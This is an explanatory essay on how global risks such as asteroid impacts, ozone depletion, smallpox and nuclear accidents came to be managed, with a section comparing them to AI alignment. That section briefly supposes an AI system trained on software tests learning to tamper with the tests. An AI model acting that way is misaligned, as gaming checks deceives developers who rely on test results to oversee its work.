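# How global risks that seemed unpreventable came to be managed, and what the same signs would look like for AI alignment

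## What it means for a global risk to be managed

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) used the term "global catastrophic risk" for anything that could cause death and destruction on a global scale, and noted that wars and plagues have done so more than once. The US Congress wrote a similar definition into law in December 2022. In Title 6 of the US Code, the term covers events grave enough to set back human civilisation as a whole, while "existential risk" means the possibility of human extinction. The law's examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from emerging technologies.

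People now manage some of these risks. A risk is managed when people measure it, have a remedy they have shown to work, have someone responsible and funded to apply that remedy, and have checks that would reveal failure. A managed risk can still cause harm, just as a city with a good fire service still has fires.

### Two senses of "unpreventable"

People have called global dangers unpreventable for two different reasons. Sometimes no means of prevention exists. An astronomer who found an asteroid on course for Earth in 1900 could have predicted the date of the collision but not prevented it, because nobody could reach the asteroid. At other times a means exists or could be developed, but people dismiss the danger or think that organising against it is hopeless. Smallpox, for example, kept killing people for almost two centuries after Edward Jenner demonstrated a vaccine in 1796. By the 1960s,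 sceptics had much more doubt about whether governments and health services could deliver the vaccine than about whether it worked.

The distinction matters because the two situations call for different work. If there is no means of dealing with a danger, someone has to invent one, and political will can't replace it. If people have dismissed the danger or despaired of it, the work is to gather evidence, persuade people and organise them. A danger can also move from one situation to the other. Spaceflight made it possible in principle to deflect an asteroid, but supporters of the idea still had to overcome ridicule before governments would pay for it.

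### Four dangers and how they ended

An asteroid more than a kilometre wide could alter the global climate and threaten civilisation. Policy makers long found the subject hard to take seriously, a problem described as a high "giggle factor" in a summary of *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks* (Baum, de Neufville and colleagues, 2022). Astronomers have now found more than 96 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids of that size, according to *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2026). In 2022 NASA, the US space agency, flew a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. That test covered only one method on one asteroid, and astronomers have yet to find many of the smaller asteroids, some of which could destroy a city.

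The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Ozone-depleting substances are man-made chemicals, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans, that thin the layer by releasing chlorine or bromine there. Manufacturers disputed the science for years, and the chemicals were so useful that a worldwide ban looked unlikely. Governments still adopted one, in stages, under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country has since ratified. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. On current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic, according to a 2022 scientific assessment cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

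Smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated. Few expected it. Campaigns against hookworm, malaria, yellow fever and yaws had already failed, and the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) doubted the new programme so much that he reportedly wanted an American to direct it, so that the Americans would take the blame if it failed. Cohen (2019) tells the story in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a review of 118 publications on the campaign. An independent committee of experts certified the eradication in December 1979 (Bhattacharya, 2008, *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*).

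Nuclear weapons pose at least two dangers that people easily confuse. A weapon could detonate by accident or without authority, or a government could use its weapons on purpose. During the Cold War several American bombers crashed while carrying hydrogen bombs, and some analysts feared that an accidental nuclear explosion was only a matter of time. Engineers redesigned the weapons, the military changed how it handled them, and no accident has yet set off a nuclear explosion. The danger of deliberate use remains, and in *Planet in Peril* (2022) the historian Michael Bess argues that nuclear weapons will threaten human existence for as long as nations compete for power and dominance.

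The four cases ended quite differently: in eradication, a slow reversal, monitoring with one tested defence, and a reduction in accidents while the larger danger remained. Because all four are successes of some kind, they are a poor sample for estimating how often humanity gets a global danger under control. Including climate change would lower the estimate considerably. The cases are more useful for seeing what people had to put in place before a danger that looked hopeless stopped looking that way.

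### Five questions to ask of any risk

The definition of a managed risk can be taken apart into five questions:

1. Has anyone found the hazard and measured it?
2. Do people know its cause?
3. Has anyone shown that a remedy works?
4. Does someone have the duty, the money and a reason to apply it?
5. Would anyone notice if it failed?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a yes to the others. For smallpox, doctors could answer yes to the third question long before anyone could answer yes to the fourth for the whole world. A WHO conference in 1960 urged countries to act together, but many declined to start vaccination programmes. Cohen judges that dedicated money from 1967 onwards was critical in changing that, even where the sums were small.

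How much people need to know about the cause depends on the remedy. Jenner developed the smallpox vaccine without knowing that a virus caused the disease. People only needed to know that smallpox passed from person to person and that the vaccine protected them against it. The remedy for ozone depletion was to stop making the substances responsible, so scientists had to identify them before anyone could write the treaty.

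The fourth question combines an agency's duty to act, its budget and its reason to hurry, but an agency can have some of these without the others. Success makes this problem worse. As smallpox cases fell, interest in funding the campaign faded, even though a few remaining cases could have restarted the epidemic.

The last question is the easiest to forget, because activity is easily mistaken for progress. National smallpox programmes tended to count the vaccinations they had given, but only a count of cases could show that the disease was still spreading among people the vaccinators had missed, sometimes in places with high overall coverage.

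ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported in November that the Antarctic ozone hole had peaked on 18 September at 10.5 million square miles (about 27 million square kilometres). NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributed the extra loss to the weather and judged the long-term recovery to be on track. Scientists can distinguish the effects of weather from a failure of the treaty because they measure the chemicals separately from the hole. The level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. But Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported that the WMO warned in September that the world's ability to track the recovery is disappearing. A risk can stay under control for some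 time after people stop monitoring it, but they would not know when it was no longer under control.

### How much cooperation a risk demands

Whether anyone has a reason to act against a global danger depends partly on what others do, because protection from it is what economists call a public good. *Why Cooperate?* (Whiteside, 2009) gives the usual definition of a public good: one person's use leaves no less for others, and typically nobody can shut others out. The standard example is a lighthouse, whose light helps every ship whether or not its owner paid. This leads to free riding, in which each beneficiary waits for someone else to pay.

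Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good was simply the sum of what everyone contributed. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the contributions can combine in other ways. The total may equal the smallest contribution, as with a chain that breaks at its weakest link, or the largest, as when a single success is enough for everybody. Suppose that three countries contribute 5, 3 and 1 units of effort:

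| Kind of good | What everyone gets | With efforts of 5, 3 and 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | the largest effort | 5 | deflecting an asteroid |
| Weakest-link | the smallest effort | 1 | eradicating smallpox |
| Total-effort | the sum of all efforts | 9 | cutting greenhouse gas emissions |

The three examples come from *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, an essay in Resources that the economist Scott Barrett wrote after the 2007 Bali climate conference. Barrett asks the reader to imagine that a massive asteroid will hit Earth in 25 years. A country with the technology to deflect it would gain so much from doing so that it would act alone if it had to. By contrast, smallpox might still exist if health workers in Somalia had not isolated the last person to catch it naturally, in 1977, and vaccinated the people around him. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and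 Barrett doubts that the same campaign could succeed today.

This seems at first to conflict with Hirshleifer's theoretical result that societies will tend to undersupply best-shot goods more badly than ordinary public goods, and weakest-link goods less badly. Someone who shirks on a weakest-link good lowers the total for everyone, including themselves, whereas with a best-shot good each person can hope that someone else will provide it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory on people who chose their contributions one after another, and the results strongly confirmed it.

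Both economists can be right, because the answer depends on the stakes. Suppose that a mission to deflect a known asteroid costs 10 and saves each of two countries 100. Each would like the other to pay, but would pay the whole 10 itself rather than lose 100. Now suppose that the 10 would instead fund a search for undiscovered asteroids, which each country values at 8. Neither will pay for the search alone, though it is worth 16 to them together. Barrett's confidence therefore makes sense for a collision that everybody can see coming, but much less sense for the earlier years of searching, when the danger is only a probability.

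Hirshleifer's more encouraging result about weakest-link goods is also limited, because it concerns only countries' willingness to contribute. A country in a civil war may be willing but unable. Cooperation then has to include help for whoever is least able to do the job.

Total-effort goods are hard to supply because each country bears the full cost of its own contribution but receives only a small share of the benefit, so it is tempted to leave the work to others. For this reason, Barrett considers limiting climate change the hardest global good to supply. Protecting the ozone layer posed much the same problem, since chemicals from every country mix in one atmosphere, yet governments did protect it. The type of good can therefore show where cooperation will be difficult without settling whether it will succeed.

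### AI alignment and why people compare it with these cases

Alignment, in artificial intelligence, means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A system that does not is misaligned. The problem arises because developers train a modern AI system, adjusting it many times so that its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. What it learns to pursue may therefore differ from what they wanted. For example, a system trained to write software that passes a set of tests might learn to write good software or to tamper with the tests, and both could earn the same scores. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but it could endanger everyone if the system can act on its own and outdo people at planning or at breaking into computers. Alignment is one part of AI safety, which also covers people deliberately using an obedient system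 to do harm.

Governments and AI companies already treat AI as a global risk alongside older ones. Congress ordered a national assessment of global catastrophic risks, and the resulting report from the research organisation RAND (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered AI together with asteroids, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and supervolcanoes. In 2023 three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a body to oversee superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The UN Secretary-General backed the idea. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts the proposal but predicts a patchwork of institutions with overlapping tasks.

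The lack of direct evidence is another reason to look at history. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* observes that warnings about superintelligent systems are easy to dismiss because nobody has ever seen one, and then looks for historical parallels. In *The Era of Global Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) argue, more practically, that people working on these dangers now can learn from what earlier efforts got right and wrong.

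*Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, by Baum and colleagues, systematically compares AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where most of them worked, gives a reason for each choice in its summary of the paper. Biotechnology, like AI, brings many benefits along with its risks. Nuclear weapons show what a race between military powers looks like. Global warming shows how profitable companies may play down a danger they help cause. Asteroids show that officials can come to take a risk seriously after years of finding it funny.

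They draw four lessons. Even extreme severity may not be enough to make people act on a risk. How people perceive a risk depends on their incentives and on their cultural and intellectual leanings, perhaps especially when its size is uncertain. The success of efforts to reduce a risk often depends on support from the people who stand to lose from those efforts. Wider social and political conditions shape both the risk and the response.

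These lessons are sensible, and they all concern motives and politics. They help most with the fourth question, about duty, money and reasons to act, and much less with the third. A vaccine existed before anyone tried to eradicate smallpox, so governments that wanted to act could. If nobody has a method that keeps very capable AI systems aligned, willing companies and governments could gain time or fund research, but they would still need the method.

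Alignment doesn't fit neatly into one category of public good either. De Neufville and Baum write in GCRI's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* that the difficulty of collective action on AI depends partly on whether a single actor or several together determine the outcome. Finding an alignment method looks like a best-shot good, since one laboratory could discover it and publish it for the rest. Using it looks more like a weakest-link good. If a single misaligned system could do worldwide harm, every developer able to build such a system, including those in the greatest hurry, would have to apply the method.

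## Finding the hazard in time: asteroid surveys

A near-Earth asteroid is one whose orbit around the Sun brings it close to the Earth's orbit. In 1980 nobody had a reliable estimate of how many there were, or knew whether one was about to hit the Earth. On 16 November 2026, the European Space Agency (ESA) had 43,112 in its catalogue. Its risk list named the 2,215 with any calculated chance of hitting the Earth, usually a tiny one. Astronomers can now give dates and odds for these possible impacts, and estimate how many near-Earth asteroids they have yet to find.

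### From the dinosaurs to a search target

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel reported high levels of iridium in a thin layer of clay that formed when the dinosaurs died out. Because iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites, they proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block the sunlight. In 1991 geologists identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico, which convinced many doubters.

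The Alvarez hypothesis made impacts a believable cause of global catastrophe, but it did not suggest what to do about them. Congress asked NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids, and in 1992 a NASA workshop led by the astronomer David Morrison published the Spaceguard Survey report. It proposed six new telescopes around the world to look for asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Nobody built that network, and astronomers later did most of the searching with smaller, existing telescopes.

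Ridicule was still an obstacle in early 1994, when Lindley Johnson, then a US Air Force officer, published a paper on how to deflect an asteroid or comet. In Smithsonian magazine's *Defenders of the Planet*, Johnson recalls that the idea still had "a bit of a giggle factor". That July, astronomers watched about 20 fragments of a comet called Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter over eight days. The fragments sent up plumes 3,000 kilometres high, according to Scientific American's *Are We Doing Enough to Protect Earth from Asteroids?*, and left marks that lasted for months. Johnson says the impacts won over many of the scoffers. This is an advocate's recollection, but Air Force planners did soon publish two reports that treated impacts as a matter of national security.

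The comet showed that large impacts still happen, but not which asteroids to look for first. Clark Chapman and David Morrison had published an analysis of that question earlier in 1994. As the physicist Boslough (2016) explains in *Defending the Only Home That We Have Ever Known*, they multiplied the frequency of impacts by the number of people one impact would kill, for each size of asteroid. An impact that happens once in a million years and kills 100 million people adds an average of 100 deaths a year. The total came to a few thousand deaths a year, mostly from rare, very large impacts, although as far as anyone knows no asteroid has ever killed a person.

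Chapman and Morrison had to guess some of the numbers. For example, they assumed that an asteroid would kill a quarter of humanity if it exceeded a threshold somewhere between 1.5 and 3 kilometres. But it made sense to look for the biggest asteroids first, whatever the exact threshold. Luckily, the biggest are also the brightest and the fewest, and only about a thousand are wider than a kilometre. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of these within ten years, and it reached that goal in 2011.

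### Estimating how many are missing

NASA could tell that it had found 90 per cent of the asteroids it was looking for, without knowing the total, because astronomers can check how often a new search turns up asteroids they already know. Suppose a telescope scans the sky without using the catalogue and sees 100 asteroids wider than a kilometre. If 95 of them are already in the catalogue, survey completeness (the share of all asteroids of that size that have been found) is about 95 per cent. If the catalogue lists 874 such asteroids, the total is about 874 ÷ 0.95, or 920. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

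The estimate is uncertain because a sample of 100 is small. Chance alone could produce 95 already known asteroids when the true completeness was anywhere from about 89 to 98 per cent. The estimate is also biased, because asteroids that are bright, or whose orbits often bring them into the night sky, are easier for every telescope to see. A new search will therefore find too many known asteroids and make the catalogue look more complete than it is. Astronomers try to correct for this bias by simulating which asteroids their telescopes would miss.

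The table's figures for the effects and frequency of impacts are Boslough's. The asteroid counts for the two larger sizes come from NASA, and the count for the smallest comes from Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*.

| Diameter | Effect of an impact | Average time between impacts | Found | Estimated still to find | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
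| Over 1 km | global destruction | 700,000 years | 874 | 50 | 95% |
| Over 140 m | regional destruction | 20,000 years | 11,373 | 14,000 | 45% |
| Roughly 50 m | local destruction | 2,000 years | 16,000 | 215,000 | 7% |

Other estimates differ by several percentage points, partly because the number still to find is itself an estimate. In February 2026 Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, said that about 40 per cent of near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres had been found (The Washington Times, 2026). By any of these figures, astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids that could threaten civilisation but very few of those that could wreck a city.

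### Why finding nothing lowers the risk

None of the kilometre-wide asteroids in the catalogue is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Finding this out counts as progress, even though a survey doesn't alter any asteroid's path, because it changes people's estimate of the risk, and they have only that estimate to base decisions on. Boslough compares a survey to looking both ways before crossing a road.

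Suppose 1,000 asteroids wider than a kilometre are in unknown orbits, and one hits the Earth every 700,000 years on average. With no other information, people have to treat each asteroid as equally likely to hit next. Astronomers then find 950 and calculate that none of them will hit in the next century. Only the 50 unknown asteroids could still hit in that time, and they would do so about once in 14 million years, so the assessed risk for the century has fallen by a factor of 20. If one of the 950 had turned out to be on a collision course, the assessed risk would have risen sharply, but people would have had time to act.

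Boslough estimates that the surveys have reduced the assessed toll from a few thousand deaths a year to about a hundred. The remaining risk comes largely from smaller asteroids, plus a small chance of a large comet. Telescopes on the ground also can't see objects coming from the direction of the Sun. An asteroid about 20 metres wide came from that direction on 15 February 2013 and exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, injuring about 1,500 people and damaging more than 7,000 buildings.

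### A law without a budget

In 2005 Congress turned to smaller objects and required NASA to find 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. An asteroid of that size could destroy a large city and its surroundings. But Congress provided no money for the search. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) reports that for five years NASA spent less on the search, usually under $4 million a year, than on travel for headquarters staff. Dreier wrote it as chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, a group that promotes space exploration. The 2020 deadline passed with well under half of the objects found.

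NASA's budget for asteroid work eventually rose from $3.7 million in 2009 to $20.4 million in 2012, $40.5 million in 2014 and $157 million in 2019, more than a fortyfold increase in ten years. But $98 million of the 2019 budget went to DART, the spacecraft for the 2022 deflection test, rather than to searching. The remaining $59 million was still about 16 times what NASA had spent in 2009.

Dreier explains the timing of the budget increases by politics, since everyone involved had known the scientific case for searching since at least 2005. A National Research Council report in 2010 set out what more money could achieve, but NASA also justified its requests by pointing to its plans for astronauts. In 2010 the White House cancelled a programme to return people to the Moon and proposed sending them to an asteroid instead, which meant finding a suitable one. It also asked for a fivefold increase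 in the search budget that year, which Congress did not provide until 2012. The 2014 increase came with a plan to drag a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon.

Local interests helped DART get funded. Congress began funding it before NASA had formally proposed it, and Dreier suspects this had much to do with the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which was in charge of the mission. The laboratory was finishing a spacecraft to study the Sun and had no planetary mission of its own to work on next.

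The White House had already settled its request for the 2014 increase when the asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk, so Dreier's argument that the explosion did not cause the increase is hard to dispute. Dreier is less convincing on why Congress funded DART, because he infers the motive from who benefited. Jim Green, who ran NASA's planetary science division, told Smithsonian magazine that the growth in funding was mainly due to Lindley Johnson, who had left the Air Force for NASA in 2003 and kept pressing the case. That is compatible with Dreier's account, because Johnson had a programme that could use more money, and the plans for astronauts gave officials a reason to provide it.

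Even with the larger budget, telescopes on the ground have struggled to find the 140-metre asteroids. Dreier put the share found by January 2019 at 40 per cent, and Fast gave the same rounded figure seven years later. Many asteroids are dark and reflect little visible light. They are easier to see by the heat they give off, but the atmosphere blocks much of that infrared light, so NASA is building an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor. NASA plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027, more than six years after the deadline Congress set.

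Scientific American reported in 2025 that the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, built to photograph the whole southern sky every few nights, was coming online. Astronomers expect Rubin and NEO Surveyor to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current telescopes can. The totals do not yet show this increase. ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) gives a count of 40,529 near-Earth asteroids. The catalogue grew by about 2,600 in the following ten and a half months, whereas astronomers found 3,398 near-Earth objects in the whole of 2025.

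### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A few nights of observations leave a newly found asteroid's future path uncertain. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile belonging to ATLAS, a search programme funded by NASA, spotted an asteroid, later named 2024 YR4, that had passed the Earth two days earlier. Three groups, at NASA, ESA and an Italian centre called NEODyS, separately calculated a chance of about 0.05 per cent that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The figure then rose for weeks, reaching 3.1 per cent on 18 February 2025, but had fallen to 0.004 per cent five days later.

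Astronomers expect this pattern when they track an asteroid that is going to miss, though it could look like a series of mistakes to someone following the news. They could say only that 2024 YR4 would be somewhere in a long, narrow band on the day of the possible impact. Smithsonian magazine's *Chance of asteroid strike in 2032 drops sharply after record setting rise* reports that the astronomer Richard Binzel compared this band to a strip of fettuccine. The Earth lay within the band, and the chance of an impact was roughly the fraction of the band that the Earth covered.

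The Earth is 12,742 kilometres across. If the band is 1.27 million kilometres long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the chance of an impact is 12,742 ÷ 1,270,000, or 1 per cent. New observations shorten the band. If it shrinks to 411,000 kilometres with the Earth still inside, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent, although the asteroid's path has not changed. Once the band no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost zero. Even at the peak of 3.1 per cent, the asteroid was about 31 times as likely to miss as to hit.

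Positions near the middle of the band are more likely than those at the ends, but this simple version treats them all as equally likely. The Independent's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will almost certainly not hit Earth* gave the band's length as about 86 times the Earth's radius when ESA put the risk at 0.16 per cent. If every position had been equally likely, the risk would have been 2 ÷ 86, or 2.3 per cent. It was much lower because the Earth was by then at the edge of the band.

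The 1 per cent mark mattered because governments and astronomers had agreed in advance what should happen when a risk passed it. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a collaboration of observatories and orbit specialists that grew out of a UN recommendation, issues a warning when an asteroid more than 10 metres wide has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. It issued its first warning outside exercises on 29 January 2025. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the odds at 1.3 per cent and the asteroid's width at 40 to 90 metres, and said that a blast could do damage up to 50 kilometres away. The places at risk lay along a line from the eastern Pacific through northern South America and Africa to South Asia.

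NASA commissioned Borzych (2025), an Air Force colonel, to review the episode in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*. NASA had alerted the US disaster agency and other departments the evening before the network's warning, and the UN's space office told member states the day after it. A separate group of space agencies, which plans missions against asteroids, met on 5 February. The case had passed that group's threshold for starting to plan, but its members decided to wait for more observations because they expected to lose little time. IAWN (2025) recorded that the network had also agreed to issue another warning if the probability of impact rose above 10 per cent, the level at which countries should start planning on the ground.

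Meanwhile, observers had little time, because the asteroid was moving away and would soon be too faint to see from the ground until 2028. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, describe how observers used larger and larger telescopes as it faded, with a week's gap around the full moon. The warning network helped them share the scarce time on the largest telescopes and made sure that more than one observatory checked each result. Measurements in the second half of February ruled out the impact. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), dated 24 February, told governments that there was no significant chance of an impact in the next century.

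The system worked, though Borzych found weak points. One radar specialist said radar could probably have settled the matter within days, but the most powerful asteroid radar, at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, had collapsed in 2020. When wildfires forced NASA's orbit specialists in California to evacuate in January, much of their work fell to one colleague in Idaho. The asteroid had also been bright enough for amateurs to photograph in August 2016, but nobody noticed it. Finding it then would have given 16 years' warning of the possible impact instead of eight.

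Kathryn Kumamoto, who heads planetary defence work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, told Scientific American that eight years of lead time would have been tight if the asteroid had been on course to hit. The magazine also reported that some specialists wondered whether the United States would have helped freely, since the line of possible impact sites never crossed its territory. This complicates Barrett's argument that a country able to deflect a massive asteroid would do so alone if it had to. A massive asteroid would threaten that country along with everyone else, but a 60-metre one might endanger only people elsewhere.

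After the danger to the Earth had passed, there was still a chance of about 4 per cent that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032, which could have endangered satellites and astronauts. Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to find out whether it would. But in February 2026, when the asteroid was far too faint for any telescope on the ground, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues found it again with the James Webb Space Telescope and ruled out the impact (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026).

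In their figures, the band of possible distances shrank again. The best estimate of the asteroid's distance from the Earth, measured along the relevant line, had been 269,000 kilometres, give or take 23,000. The asteroid would hit the Moon only if that distance was between 257,870 and 260,500 kilometres. This narrow target lay near the middle of the band, which is why the chance of impact was 4 per cent. The new estimate was 280,610 kilometres, give or take 720, which left the target far outside the band. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre. De Wit and colleagues expect such cases to become more common as new surveys find small asteroids faster than other telescopes can track them.

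## Proving the cause: chlorine and the ozone layer

Nobody doubts that a large asteroid would do damage if it hit the Earth, so astronomers only have to show that one is coming. The harm from CFCs, the chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, was much harder to establish. CFCs destroy ozone many kilometres up and years after their release, and ozone levels vary naturally with the seasons and the weather. Thirteen years passed between the first argument that CFCs would thin the ozone layer and the treaty to control them. Governments signed that treaty before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica.

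### The 1974 argument

An ozone molecule consists of three oxygen atoms (O₃), whereas the oxygen that people breathe has two (O₂). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would eventually happen to the CFCs that industry was making, then about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main kinds. Rain does not wash these gases out of the air, and they react with almost nothing near the ground. Molina and Rowland concluded that they would drift up into the stratosphere, which begins 12 to 15 kilometres up and contains most of the ozone. Strong ultraviolet light there would break them apart and release chlorine atoms, which would take part in two reactions:

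Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide collides with a loose oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms pair up to form ordinary oxygen, which frees the chlorine atom to react with another ozone molecule.

The chain stops when the chlorine forms a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride, which it can make by taking a hydrogen atom from methane. By Molina and Rowland's figures, this reaction could be about 10,000 times slower than the one with ozone. A single chlorine atom could therefore react with thousands of ozone molecules before the chain stopped, although other reactions would undo some of the damage. Another reaction could later free the chlorine from the hydrogen chloride.

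The process is also slow to end. Solomon explains in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (1999) that only about a tenth of the air in the lower atmosphere passes through the upper stratosphere every five years. One common CFC therefore lasts about 50 years on average. If all emissions stopped, 37 per cent of it would remain after 50 years and 14 per cent after a century. Molina and Rowland warned that any observed loss of ozone would probably keep getting worse for some time.

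Nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone. Molina and Rowland had calculated it from good evidence that CFCs were building up in the air and from laboratory measurements of how fast chlorine reacts with ozone. They noted that they had considered only reactions between gases, because almost nothing was known about chlorine's reactions on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere, which later turned out to matter a great deal.

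### The industry's case for waiting

Du Pont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop making them if credible scientific evidence showed that they threatened health. The industry thought Molina and Rowland had offered only a hypothesis, which did not justify banning valuable products. CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, unlike some of the refrigerants they had replaced. If the predicted loss of ozone was small and gradual, waiting a few years for more research would do little harm, whereas a hasty ban could needlessly eliminate jobs and cost money.

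This was a reasonable argument, and later forecasts seemed to support it. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who both worked on NASA's satellite measurements of ozone, recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that before the hole appeared, scientists expected the world's total ozone to fall by only about 1 per cent a decade. Ozone varies so much naturally, and instruments drift so easily, that researchers did not expect to detect such a change for ten years or more.

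But by the same forecast, waiting for an answer would have meant at least another decade of CFCs accumulating in the atmosphere, and most of them would have stayed there for decades more. US output of these chemicals had grown by 8.7 per cent a year in the 1960s, fast enough to more than double in ten years. Waiting also depended on scientists knowing where to look. They expected the first clear losses about 40 kilometres up, where ozone varies least, but the first dramatic loss was much lower, over Antarctica.

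### The discovery of the hole

Jonathan Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977 and had to check a backlog of handwritten ozone readings from its base at Halley Bay. The readings came from a Dobson spectrophotometer, a ground-based instrument that measures how much ultraviolet light gets through the ozone above it. Shanklin recounts in UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* that he planned to compare the latest figures with older ones for an open day and reassure visitors that they could keep using their spray cans. Instead he found that ozone in the Antarctic spring had been falling since the late 1970s. By 1984 the layer over Halley Bay was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin announced the discovery in May 1985 in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*.

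A NASA satellite had recorded the same losses. Its software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, as possible errors but kept them, according to Richard McPeters, who was in charge of processing the data. In a letter printed in IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), he denied the popular story that the software threw the readings away because they looked impossible. When the team processed the data for October 1983, about nine months late, they noticed a sudden rise in flags. They checked the readings against the ground station at the South Pole, which had reported a normal 300 units, but the station's operators had used the wrong wavelengths.

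Correct readings from the South Pole confirmed the satellite's figures in October 1984, and the team submitted a summary to a conference that December, five months before the British paper appeared. McPeters was defending his own team, but the date of the summary supports his account. The two groups had also missed chances to compare their readings. Halley Bay did not send its readings to the international archive that NASA used. When Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm his low values, the letter went to a centre that did not run the satellite instruments.

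Farman and colleagues blamed the failure to predict the hole partly on models that represented the atmosphere as a single column of air at 30 degrees north, the latitude of Cairo. Scientists often took the results as estimates for the whole world, although air at that latitude doesn't go through the polar night or get as cold as air over Antarctica. The models also left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, which Molina and Rowland had left out too.

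### Three explanations

Farman and colleagues suspected that chlorine was responsible and that extreme cold made Antarctica unusually sensitive to it. In 1986 Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, proposed how the cold could have this effect. Most chlorine in the lower stratosphere is in two compounds that do not attack ozone, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). In the Antarctic winter the air becomes so cold that clouds form even in the very dry stratosphere. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, the two compounds react with each other:

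HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the Sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine molecules (Cl₂) into atoms, which destroy ozone. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, which makes the damage worse because nitrogen compounds in the air would otherwise turn the chlorine back into chlorine nitrate. The theory explained why the hole appeared over Antarctica and why in spring.

The second reaction in Molina and Rowland's chain could not account for much of the ozone loss there, because it needs loose oxygen atoms, which are scarce so low in the stratosphere. Chemists found another route, in which two molecules of chlorine monoxide join and sunlight then helps to free their chlorine. Because two of these molecules have to meet, doubling the amount of chlorine monoxide makes them join four times as fast.

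Two rival explanations, solar activity and a change in air circulation, did not involve CFCs. Particles from the Sun produce nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, and supporters of the solar theory thought that an unusually large amount had sunk into the stratosphere after the Sun's activity peaked in 1979, and had destroyed the ozone. The circulation theory was that air over Antarctica had begun to rise in spring instead of sinking, which brought up air containing little ozone from below. Bowman (1986) argued from satellite data that changes in circulation had contributed to the decline. Supporters of this theory also noted that temperatures had fallen wherever ozone had, and that ozone had declined even in places too warm for the clouds.

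Later in 1986, an expedition to McMurdo, the US base in Antarctica, ruled out the solar theory. The theory predicted a lot of nitrogen oxides and a loss of ozone near the top of the stratosphere. The researchers measured less nitrogen dioxide than they had found anywhere else in the world, and most of the ozone loss was between 12 and 20 kilometres up. They also measured 0.5 to 2 parts per billion of chlorine monoxide, at least 50 times the usual amount at that height.

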